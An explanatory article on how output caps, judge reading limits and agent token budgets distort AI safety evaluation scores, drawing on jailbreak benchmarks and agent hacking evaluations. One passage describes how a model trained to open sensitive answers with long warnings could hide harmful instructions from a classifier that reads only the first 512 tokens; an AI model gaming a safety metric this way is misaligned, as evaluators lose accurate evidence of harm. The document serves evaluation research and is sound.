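# Output length and token budgets as confounds in AI safety evaluations

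## How a model's output becomes a safety score

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when someone tries to misuse it, or whether it can carry out a task that a malicious user could exploit to cause harm. Companies run these tests before releasing a model, government institutes run their own, and academic researchers use them to compare models, attacks and defences. Most of the systems tested are language models, which read and write text in tokens (often short words or parts of words). The result is nearly always a number, such as the share of harmful requests the model declined or the share of hacking exercises it solved.

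A safety score depends on the model's dispositions and abilities, but also on how many tokens the evaluators let the model write, how they treat an answer that is cut off, and which program they use to grade answers. These choices can give two equally safe models different scores if one writes more than the other. Following one prompt from start to finish shows where this happens.

### One prompt, from request to rate

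*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "Can you guide me to create a phishing website?" (A phishing website imitates a real one to steal passwords.) An evaluator may send the request unchanged or may first apply a jailbreak, which rewords the request or adds text to try to get past the model's safety training. Either way, the prompt P goes to the system L with configuration parameters φ, and the response is R = L(P; φ). The parameters include the system prompt, the temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and the output cap (the maximum number of tokens the model may write in one response). The cap therefore affects the response before anyone judges it.

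The model writes one token after another until something stops it. Usually the answer simply ends. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists six other possibilities:

- the response reached its cap
- the text filled the context window, which is the most text the model can handle at once
- the model wrote a string that the developer had set as a stop signal
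- the model called a tool and is waiting for the result
- a loop of tool calls on Anthropic's own servers reached its limit
- the system declined the request

The service uses a separate field from the text to report why the model stopped generating. An evaluator who saves only the text can't easily tell half of a long phishing guide from the whole of a short one. They can also miss a refusal, because the service returns it as an ordinary successful response and marks it only in that field.

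The next step is parsing, in which a program called a parser extracts an answer or a verdict from free text. In a multiple-choice test, the parser has to find the letter that the model chose. The answer to the phishing request doesn't need parsing, since all of it goes to the scorer. But if the scorer is a language model, a parser still has to find the verdict in the scorer's output.

The scorer may receive only part of what the model produced. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lets each target model generate up to 16,384 tokens, strips the model's hidden reasoning, and passes at most 1,024 tokens of the visible answer to a classifier. If a model wrote a complete phishing guide longer than 1,024 tokens, the classifier would receive only the first part.

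Last, the evaluator averages the verdicts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\,y)$$

Here y is the harmful behaviour, g is the attack method that produced the N test prompts x₁ to x_N, and f_T(x_i) is the T tokens of text that model f generates for prompt x_i. The classifier c returns 1 if that text shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. T is part of the definition, so changing it changes the text being classified and may change the rate for the same model and attack.

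Evaluators also have to choose which failures to count in the denominator of an average. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), this depends on whose output failed. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with four samples: a right answer, a wrong answer, a crash in the scoring program, and a grading model's verdict that the parser could not read. Inspect reports an accuracy of one half because it counts only the first two samples. If the model under test had written the unreadable text in the fourth sample, Inspect would have marked that sample wrong and kept it in the average, and accuracy would have been one third. Empty answers and detected refusals also stay in the denominator, with a value of zero. The rationale is that a grading model is part of the measuring instrument, so its failures are not evidence about the model under test.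 This convention seems sensible, but another laboratory could choose a different one.

### The main scores

| Score | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the model declines | High is good if the requests are harmful |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model declines | Low is good |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test prompts, usually adversarial, that obtain the harmful behaviour | Low is good |
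| Win rate | Share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer | Depends on what the judge had to compare |
| Agent task success | Share of tasks that an agent completes | In tests of dangerous abilities, high is a warning |

A refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which requests the model was given. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* therefore reports harmless responses to violating requests separately from refusals of benign requests. Tests for the latter use prompts that only sound dangerous. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" A model that refused everything would score perfectly on violating requests, such as a phishing request, but fail on benign ones like this.

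The attack success rate can differ from one minus the refusal rate, because a model can agree to help with a phishing site and then write nothing usable, or apologise first and then help. The rate also depends on how evaluators treat repeated attempts. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it counts harmful goals that an attacker achieved, and some evaluators count a goal as achieved if any one of K responses succeeds. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the same model, a 1% chance of success on one attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

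Other evaluations test agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent can, for instance, break into a practice computer. The score, called agent task success, is the share of such tasks that the agent completes.

### Four kinds of scorer

The oldest scoring method, which also needs the least compute, searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If it finds none, it counts the attack as a success. One of the three procedures in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) works this way, and when an attack yields several responses, it counts the attack as a success if any one of them contains no refusal phrase. The method never checks whether a response is harmful, so a paragraph about gardening with no refusal phrase would also count as a success.

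A trained classifier is a model fitted to examples of harmful and harmless responses. It reads the request and the response and returns a label. Mazeika and colleagues require such classifiers to pass a preliminary test on three difficult kinds of text: responses that refuse at first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request.

A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model that grades the response against a list of criteria supplied by the evaluator. It can grade by degree, which suits a question like "how much would this help a criminal?" better than a yes or no. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, grades responses on whether they legitimise a harm and whether they enable it. It uses several judge models together and calibrates them against human verdicts.

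A pairwise judge reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Because the judge never scores an answer alone, any difference between the two answers can affect its choice, including length.

The choice of scoring method matters for the phishing request. If the response opens with an apology and a refusal but then spends three paragraphs explaining, "for training purposes", roughly how such a site works, the phrase matcher records a refusal and a good classifier records a successful attack. A rubric judge might rate the harm near the middle of its scale, and the pairwise judge's verdict depends on the other answer. Beyer and colleagues report that research groups choose among classifiers and judges largely at their own discretion, and that some papers don't specify their method at all.

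### Answer length, output cap and token budget

Discussions of length often conflate answer length, output caps and token budgets. Answer length is how much the model wrote. An output cap is a setting that limits how much it can write in one response. A token budget is a setting that limits the total tokens an agent can use on one task, normally counting input, reasoning and output over all its steps.

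If an answer is 200 tokens long under a cap of 4,000, the model finished before reaching the cap, and raising the cap to 8,000 should make no difference. An answer of exactly 4,000 tokens under the same cap was probably cut off. Answer length is harder to interpret with reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that the reasoning and the answer count toward the same cap, so a response can reach it before any visible text appears. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the same shared cap for Claude.

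Token budgets are hard to compare because there are several ways to count tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent that checks a software project for security flaws in three calls to the model. The agent generates 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens on the three calls, and between calls it reads a total of 4,000 tokens of tool output. Anthropic counts each of these tokens once, for a total of 19,000. But the agent's software resends the whole conversation with every call, which adds up to about 20,800 input tokens. For the same work, counting everything sent and generated would give about 36,000 tokens, and counting only output would give 15,000. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect's token limit counts all tokens by default, and the evaluator can switch it to output only or to a weighted mix. A stated budget of 500,000 tokens is therefore incomplete without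 the counting rule.

Budgets also differ in what happens when they run out. Anthropic's task budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it. The model receives a running countdown, which helps it finish in time. In Inspect, the token limit ends the run, and the scorer grades whatever output exists by then.

### How length and budget enter a score

A confound is a factor that both affects the measured score and differs between the things compared, so that an observer mistakes its effect for a real difference. If a faulty parser discards one answer in ten from every model at random, the published scores are worse than they should be, but no model gains an advantage. If it discards mostly long answers, it biases the comparison between a model that writes long answers and one that writes shorter ones. Giving both models the same settings does not guarantee a fair comparison, since a length cap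 that one model never reaches may cut off half of the other's answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the problem into a formula. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real successes that it recognises, and FPR its false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly labels successes. The attack success rate that an evaluator should expect to measure is

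$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are still 0.46 and 0.60 if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's responses, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second's. The second system looks clearly less safe, though only the judge's mistakes differ. If the second system writes longer answers, and longer answers make this judge more likely to call a response harmful, then length is the confound.

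Length or budget can get into a score by four routes.

1. The cap cuts the answer off, and the scorer grades a fragment. Which way this pushes the score depends on the scorer. A phishing guide that stops after its polite introduction looks harmless to a classifier, while a phrase matcher finds no refusal and records a successful attack. A limit on how much text the judge receives has the same effect as a cap on the model.
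2. The parser fails. A long answer may bury the final choice where the parser does not look, and a truncated one may never reach it. The sample then counts as wrong or drops out of the average, according to the evaluator's convention.
3. The judge reacts to length itself and scores a longer text differently although its substance is the same. Researchers call this length bias or verbosity bias.
4. The agent runs out of tokens before it finishes. UK AISI notes that Inspect nearly always scores such runs as incorrect. In a test of dangerous abilities that makes the model look safer, whether it was stuck or one step from the end.

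Length can also affect a safety score for legitimate reasons. A phishing guide that explains every stage is longer than one that only names the stages, and it is more useful to a thief, so a judge that rates it as more harmful may be responding to what it should measure. Similarly, if two agents can both break into the same computer but one needs ten times as many tokens, that difference matters to a defender.

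Most of the disagreement about length and budgets in safety evaluation is about how to tell these cases apart. Neither the score nor the token count distinguishes them, since an 800-token answer can be padded with repetition or full of working instructions.

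## One fixed output length or the full answer

An evaluator who grades a model's reply to a single harmful request can stop every model at the same number of tokens or let each model finish. In 2024, HarmBench used a fixed length and asked other researchers to adopt it. A year later, Beyer and colleagues argued for judging the whole answer.

### The 512-token standard

In the HarmBench paper, Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work on attacks, with no common rule for how many tokens (T) the target model should generate. When they varied T and scored the output by phrase matching, the measured attack success rate changed by up to 30%. They concluded that comparisons of attack success rates across papers were "effectively meaningless".

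The direction of the change follows from how phrase matching works. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time. If the evaluator stops the model at 100 tokens, they get the opening of the text they would have had at 512. The extra text can add a refusal phrase, but it can't remove one. Let R be the position of the first refusal phrase in an answer, with R infinite if there isn't one. A phrase matcher that searches all of the collected text records a success whenever R is greater than T, so

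$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrase}}(T) = P(R > T)$$

The share of answers with no refusal phrase in their first T tokens can only fall or stay level as T grows. A short limit therefore makes models look less safe, especially those that refuse late, for instance after a paragraph restating the request. If the 30% difference is in percentage points, then in the worst case about 30 in every 100 answers had their first refusal phrase between the shortest and longest lengths tried.

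A scorer that looks for harmful content moves in the opposite direction. Let H be the position by which an answer contains enough harmful material to count, with H infinite for a harmless answer. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{content}}(T) = P(H \le T)$$

As the output limit grows, the share of answers scored harmful can only rise or stay level, provided that later text never reverses a "harmful" verdict. Under a short limit, scoring with a content classifier makes models look safer than they are.

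Mazeika and colleagues replaced the scorer with a content classifier they trained, and changed T to 512 so that the new metric would converge. In the formula above, convergence means that few answers first become harmful after token 512. Their marking criteria also affect how the classifier treats a truncated answer. An instance of the harmful behaviour has to be unambiguous, and very short or vague instances don't count, so a sentence or two of compliance just before the cut may not be enough. But the model only has to make a clear attempt. Faulty code still counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness separately from skill.

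The three preliminary tests for classifiers showed how unreliable phrase matching was:

| Kind of text | Phrase matching, % correct | HarmBench classifier, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at first, then complies | 45.2 | 95.7 |
| Random harmless paragraph | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Harmful, but unrelated to the request | 35.2 | 93.4 |

On ordinary test answers, phrase matching agreed with human labels about 70% of the time and the new classifier about 93%. More recent work has found much larger gaps between scorers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one family of attacks had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge that followed written scoring instructions. Changing the scorer can matter more than changing the length, and fixing the length at 512 does not correct a bad scorer's errors.

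A fixed length limits the compute needed to run 18 attack methods against 33 models, and it lets later teams compare their results with the published ones. The classifier's accuracy is also best established for answers of this length, since the hand-labelled answers came from HarmBench's own runs.

But whether the metric converges at 512 tokens depends on the models and prompts. The 33 models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now old. A newer model that writes longer answers may reach the harmful part much later. The standard suits reasoning models even less, since their hidden reasoning alone can use up 512 tokens.

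### The case for the full answer

Beyer and colleagues would let the model write until it produces its end-of-turn token, which signals that the reply is complete, and have the judge read the whole reply. They argue that this comes closest to real use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a phishing site normally receives the full reply, so all of it can contribute to harm.

One of HarmBench's own premises supports scoring the full answer. Mazeika and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both try to improve their scores, which gives them a reason to exploit weaknesses in any metric. A fixed length is easy to exploit. A developer could train a model to open every sensitive answer with 500 tokens of warnings, and a content classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens would find almost nothing harmful, though users would still get the instructions. Ordinary training toward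 cautious-sounding answers could have the same effect without the developer intending it.

Judging full answers costs more and still requires a token limit, because some models fall into repetition and never produce the end-of-turn token. The evaluator can set the limit high enough that few answers reach it, but still has to decide how to handle those few, for example whether to treat them as missing data.

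The method also depends on software that correctly recognises the end of a turn. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a testing toolbox from Tim Beyer's research group at the Technical University of Munich, lists incorrect or incomplete end-of-turn tokens as a common fault in widely used model implementations. If the software checks for the wrong token, the model may continue past its real answer, and the judge will then grade text that no user would have received.

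The same group found that processing several prompts at once to save time, as evaluators do, can change what a model writes even under greedy decoding. With Llama 3.1 8B, the usual implementation reproduced the single-prompt output over 256 tokens only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the group's corrected version. One changed token can alter everything after it, so the problem is more likely to affect long answers than short ones. The two formulas above therefore rely on a relationship between short and long runs that holds only if the evaluator cuts the same stored text at different points.

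### One answer scored at three lengths

Suppose a model receives the phishing request and writes 670 tokens. In the first 200, it writes that the subject is sensitive and that phishing is illegal, but uses none of the phrases on the matcher's list. It then gives working instructions until token 600. After a few closing remarks, it writes "I'm sorry, I should not have shared this" at token 650.

| Text scored | Phrase matcher | Content classifier |
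|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | Attack succeeded: no refusal phrase | Attack failed: only hedging |
| First 512 tokens | Attack succeeded: still no refusal phrase | Attack succeeded: 312 tokens of instructions |
| Full answer | Attack failed: finds the apology | Attack succeeded: the instructions are still there |

The two scorers agree only at 512 tokens. At 100 tokens, the phrase matcher's verdict is correct for the full answer, but only by luck, because it would have given the same verdict to an answer that hedged and then stopped. On the full answer, the matcher records a refusal because of the late apology, even though the user already has the instructions.

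Here the content classifier gives the same verdict on the first 512 tokens as on the full answer, so the choice between HarmBench's standard and Beyer and colleagues' makes no difference. The choice would matter if the hedging lasted for 500 tokens. With the 512-token limit, the classifier would then receive only 12 tokens of compliance, too few to count under HarmBench's criteria, and would mark the attack as failed. If it received the full answer, it would mark the attack as successful.

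The bottom-right cell of the table assumes that the apology doesn't change the classifier's verdict. The criteria support this, because an answer with caveats or warnings still counts if the harmful behaviour occurred alongside them. However, none of the three preliminary tests used an answer that complied first and retracted afterwards. An evaluator who moves to full answers should probably add such a test, since a 512-token limit often cuts off late retractions.

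### Limits on writing and limits on reading

HarmBench's formula contains one length, T, because the classifier reads everything that the model writes. Many evaluations have another limit, which can be called K: the most tokens of an answer that the judge receives. If head_K means "keep the first K tokens", the rate becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(\mathrm{head}_K(f_T(x_i)),\,y\big)$$

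For a model without hidden reasoning, the judge's input depends on the smaller of T and K. Stopping the model at 512 tokens gives the judge the same text as letting it write 8,000 and passing on the first 512, assuming both limits use the same tokenizer. But only the second method leaves the full answer on disk, where anyone can score it again at another length.

With a reasoning model, the two limits can give very different results. Suppose a model produces 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a visible answer of 900 tokens. If the generation cap T is 512 and includes reasoning, the judge receives an empty answer. If the model can finish and the judge's reading limit K is 512, the judge receives more than half of the visible text. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses limits of 16,384 tokens for writing and 1,024 for reading. These avoid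 the empty answer in nearly all such cases, but by the standard of Beyer and colleagues, the classifier may still be judging a partial answer.

Some limits on how much text is read are accidental. *AdversariaLLM* also lists inconsistent trimming of long texts, which happens when the software has the wrong value for a model's context length. An evaluator may then score trimmed answers while believing they are complete.

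The shortest possible limit is one token. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) measures refusal from the first output token alone and acknowledges that this fails when a harmful answer begins with the same token as a refusal.

### Experiments that varied the length

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) tested several generation lengths on diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The generation length is the number of blanks, so it is a different kind of setting from an output cap. The text a diffusion model writes to fit 128 blanks may have little in common with the first 128 tokens of what it would have written in 512. The argument that the content-based rate can only rise with T therefore doesn't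 apply.

The researchers used one automated attack on a model called LLaDA-1.5 and on versions of it with additional safety training. For the original model, the attack success rate fell steadily as the output got shorter. The retrained versions did not follow this pattern. A version trained on safe answers had a higher success rate at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. Another version, trained to refuse harmful requests, was more vulnerable than the original at 256 tokens, so an evaluator who tested only at that length would have concluded that refusal training made the model less safe. At 512 tokens, the attack succeeded 49.6% of the time against the refusal-trained version and 70.6% against the original.

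Some of this unevenness may be noise. The safety tests used 160 prompts, so a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The 21-point gap at 512 tokens is well outside that margin, but smaller differences between neighbouring lengths might not be. The experiment also covers only one attack and one family of models. I don't expect ordinary models to show the same irregular pattern when an evaluator cuts stored answers at different points.

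Jeung and colleagues used 512 tokens for their other experiments because that length gave consistently high success rates and so made a demanding test. HarmBench had chosen the same length so that its metric would converge. Choosing a length for its high success rates is sensible when stress-testing a defence, but the resulting rates poorly estimate how the models would behave at other lengths.

The paper's own defence shows why the scorer still matters. It trains the model to fill harmful positions with the end-of-sequence marker, so a refusal can be an empty answer, or one that agrees to help and then stops. A content classifier should mark both as harmless, but a phrase matcher would find no refusal phrase in either and record two successful attacks, whatever the length setting.

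Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, used a cap of 128 tokens to test whether one kind of harm depends on long answers. They gave models harmless requests and looked for answers that did what the user asked but added something harmful. In one type, which they call excessive response, the harmful part comes after the model has completed the task. For example, an agent correctly explains how to free up disk space and then recommends risky file deletions. Because the harm comes at the end, one might expect a short cap to remove much of it.

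Under the 128-token cap, the rates for all nine models were within two percentage points of the main results. Six went up slightly and three went down. GPT-4o, for example, went from 67.5% to 68.7%, and Gemma-2-27b from 75.8% to 74.6%. These figures are for prompts that the researchers had optimised to bring out the behaviour. If they repeated the optimisation under the cap, it may have favoured prompts that produce harm early. But the rates for randomly sampled prompts, which were much lower, also moved by less than two points.

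Chen and colleagues conclude that excessive response is separate from a general tendency to write too much. The numbers fit that conclusion but need checking, because at least one of the paper's tables probably contains a copying error. The paper repeats two columns from the 128-token test, digit for digit, in a comparison with other methods, and one of them appears there under a different method's name. Even if the figures are right, they show only that this kind of harm tends to fit into a short answer, whereas a detailed phishing guide may not fit.

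### Reporting the limit

Evaluators can satisfy both positions by letting the model finish, storing the answer, and scoring it once in full and once on its first 512 tokens. This works for ordinary language models because the shorter text is the beginning of the longer one. For diffusion models, evaluators would have to run the test again at each length.

*GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding ability, reports the cap for each model and how many responses reached it. The study let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 250,000 tokens, and also scored the same runs as if they had stopped at 128,000. The higher limit raised the model's score by 3.2 points, to 70.0. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached the 128,000-token cap in 500 single-response runs, so a higher cap could not have raised its score.

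Safety evaluations could likewise report the limit on how much the model writes, the limit on how much the judge reads, and the share of answers that reached each limit. The last figure is the most useful for a reader comparing two models. A 512-token cap matters little if only 2% of answers reach it. But if one model reaches it in 5% of its answers and another in 60%, the evaluator has mostly read complete answers from the first and truncated ones from the second. *AdversariaLLM* makes part of this reporting easier by saving all the settings needed to repeat a run, along with the exact tokens that went into the model. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, includes 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when they configure a judge differently from the original.

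## One token budget or results across many budgets

Besides capping each response, evaluators who test agents have to decide when to stop the whole run, which may include hundreds of model calls. They can give every model the same token budget and report one score, or let the agents run much longer and report the score at each budget along the way.

### The case for one matched budget

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results could be compared over time, though AISI knew this limit was low. The paper estimated each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

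The low token limit also kept the test hard enough for evaluators to estimate a horizon, which they can only do if the model fails some tasks. Without the limit, the newest models failed so few that the calculation no longer worked. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. But a test that stays hard because agents run short of tokens partly measures how efficiently they use them.

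Larger budgets also cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 5 million to 10 million tokens helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

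A single budget can also match a real situation. If a company's product stops each session at 2 million tokens, a score at 2 million is a better predictor of what its customers can do than a score at 50 million.

*More compute, more capability*, a later post from AISI, argues that evaluators should report a capability curve, which plots task success against the agent's token budget. If success is still rising when the tokens run out, a single score is only a lower bound on the model's capability and doesn't show how much more the model can do. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the same budget understates their capability by more.

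### How to draw a capability curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study behind much of that post, build the curve from long runs. For run i, let s_i be 1 if the agent ever solves the task and 0 if it never does, and let κ_i be the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The run's score at budget t, and the average over N runs, are

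$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

The term **1**(κ_i ≤ t) is 0 until the run has used κ_i tokens and 1 from then on. To see whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the cap, they calculate

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where y is the average score in percentage points. The result is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, judged from the last doubling. They treat anything below one point as weak growth.

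Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. It solves the task in three runs, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 12 million tokens, and never solves it in the other two.

| Budget (tokens) | Runs solved | Score | Slope if this were the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 4 million | 2 of 5 | 40% | 66 |
| 10 million | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 |
| 20 million | 3 of 5 | 60% | 66 |
| 50 million | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 |

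An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would see no gain since 5 million and might conclude that the agent had reached its limit, even though its next success came at 12 million.

More runs smooth the curve, but one or two late successes can still determine whether it counts as rising. The evaluators ran each model only five times on the longest task in the study and scored each run by how many of 32 steps the model completed. One extra step in one run during the last doubling of the budget would add 0.6 points to the average and produce a slope of about 2, enough to count as still rising. In the set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, two late successes among 355 runs would be enough. "Still rising at the cap" is therefore a weak claim unless the size of the slope is also reported.

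The curve also assumes that an agent with a budget of 2.5 million tokens would act the same way as an agent with 50 million does over its first 2.5 million. That may be false if the agent is told its budget. METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, tells its agents how many tokens they have left. In a comparison of agent software, METR (2026) says that an agent with too few tokens might rush to submit many of its answers just before the end.

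### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. TerminalBench covers command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro covers software engineering problems, and FrontierMath covers expert-level mathematics. HealthBench uses medical conversations, which a judge grades against doctors' rubrics. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and the researchers removed the multiple-choice ones so that agents couldn't guess from the options.

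They added two sets of hacking results that AISI had already collected. One covers 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent exploits a weakness to obtain a hidden string. Ten models attempted them, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other covers The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that Folkerts and colleagues described in an earlier 2026 paper. Five models attempted it, with up to 100 million tokens. The newest model in either set was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

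The budgets count input, reasoning and output tokens over the whole run. Each call to one of the six models can use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens. A run of 10 million tokens would overflow the model's context window, so once the conversation passes 130,000 tokens, the software has the model summarize the earlier turns and continue from the summary.

On the five main benchmarks, the agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer was right or wrong. In the other, the software reported whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. To keep agents from repeatedly submitting the same answer, a judge model ended a run when at least three consecutive answers had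 the same meaning.

### What the extra tokens added

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own token cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically use, to find out how much those evaluations miss.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget | Budget tested | Mean gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
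| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads in the first two rows are almost as large as the gains, which suggests that some models gained very little and others more than 20 points. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so its average gain is equivalent to solving about one and a half more tasks.

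The paper finds smaller gains on the two software benchmarks than AISI's post, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering performance by about 25%. Most of the difference arises because the paper starts from larger budgets. Where published budgets span a range, it measures the gain from the highest one. For SWE-Bench Pro, it starts at 16 million tokens, which is above the post's maximum. For TerminalBench, it starts at 7.3 million, which the researchers derived from the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median task has a limit of 15 minutes, so the paper probably understates how much performance an ordinary TerminalBench evaluation misses.

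The post's percentages are probably also relative. It reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens, while the paper reports about 12 points from a much lower starting budget to the same cap. A cumulative curve never falls, so if both figures were in points and described the same runs, the shorter stretch couldn't have the larger gain. The six models averaged 65.7% on TerminalBench at the cap, so a relative gain of 25% is about 13 points. If those 13 points were spread evenly over the tenfold increase on a log scale, the stretch from 7.3 to 10 million tokens would contribute 1.8. The paper reports 1.3, so the two sources agree fairly well.

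McFadyen and colleagues also examined why newer models do better. On all six benchmarks they could analyse this way, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models also succeeded more consistently on tasks they were able to solve. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six. Using fewer tokens for the same work would make a fixed budget less restrictive over time, but newer models also take on harder tasks that need long runs, which can make it more restrictive.

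### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved a task against the time a skilled person needs for it, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law,

$$\text{tokens} \approx a \cdot (\text{human time})^{b}$$

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person an hour should therefore need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. (The post's own examples, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, imply a steeper rise, so both are best read as rough.) A fixed budget leaves short tasks untouched and ends long ones before even the most economical agent could finish. The failures then look like a lack of ability on long tasks.

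The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. If tokens were the only obstacle and the power law held exactly, a budget 20 times larger would allow tasks at least 20 times longer. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, so other weaknesses must also be limiting the agents.

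The 14-hour figure should be treated with caution because it is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, unless AISI has added longer tasks since it published its estimates at 2.5 million tokens. At that time, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. METR also has too few long tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also from METR, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

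The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months. A government that tracked only the low-budget trend would therefore expect dangerous abilities later than one that tracked the high-budget trend for the same models.

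The Last Ones shows the effect on a single long task. The agent starts with a foothold in a small, undefended corporate network and has to steal data from an internal database, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens, so at a budget of 10 million every model would have had a completion rate of zero. With up to 100 million, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models can therefore complete the task, but ten attempts are too few to establish which is better. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

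### Correctness feedback and repeated guesses

These curves may overstate the models' capabilities. If an agent can submit hundreds of answers and is told when one is right, part of the rise comes from repeated guessing.

The effect of feedback depends on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded. On FrontierMath, larger budgets added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

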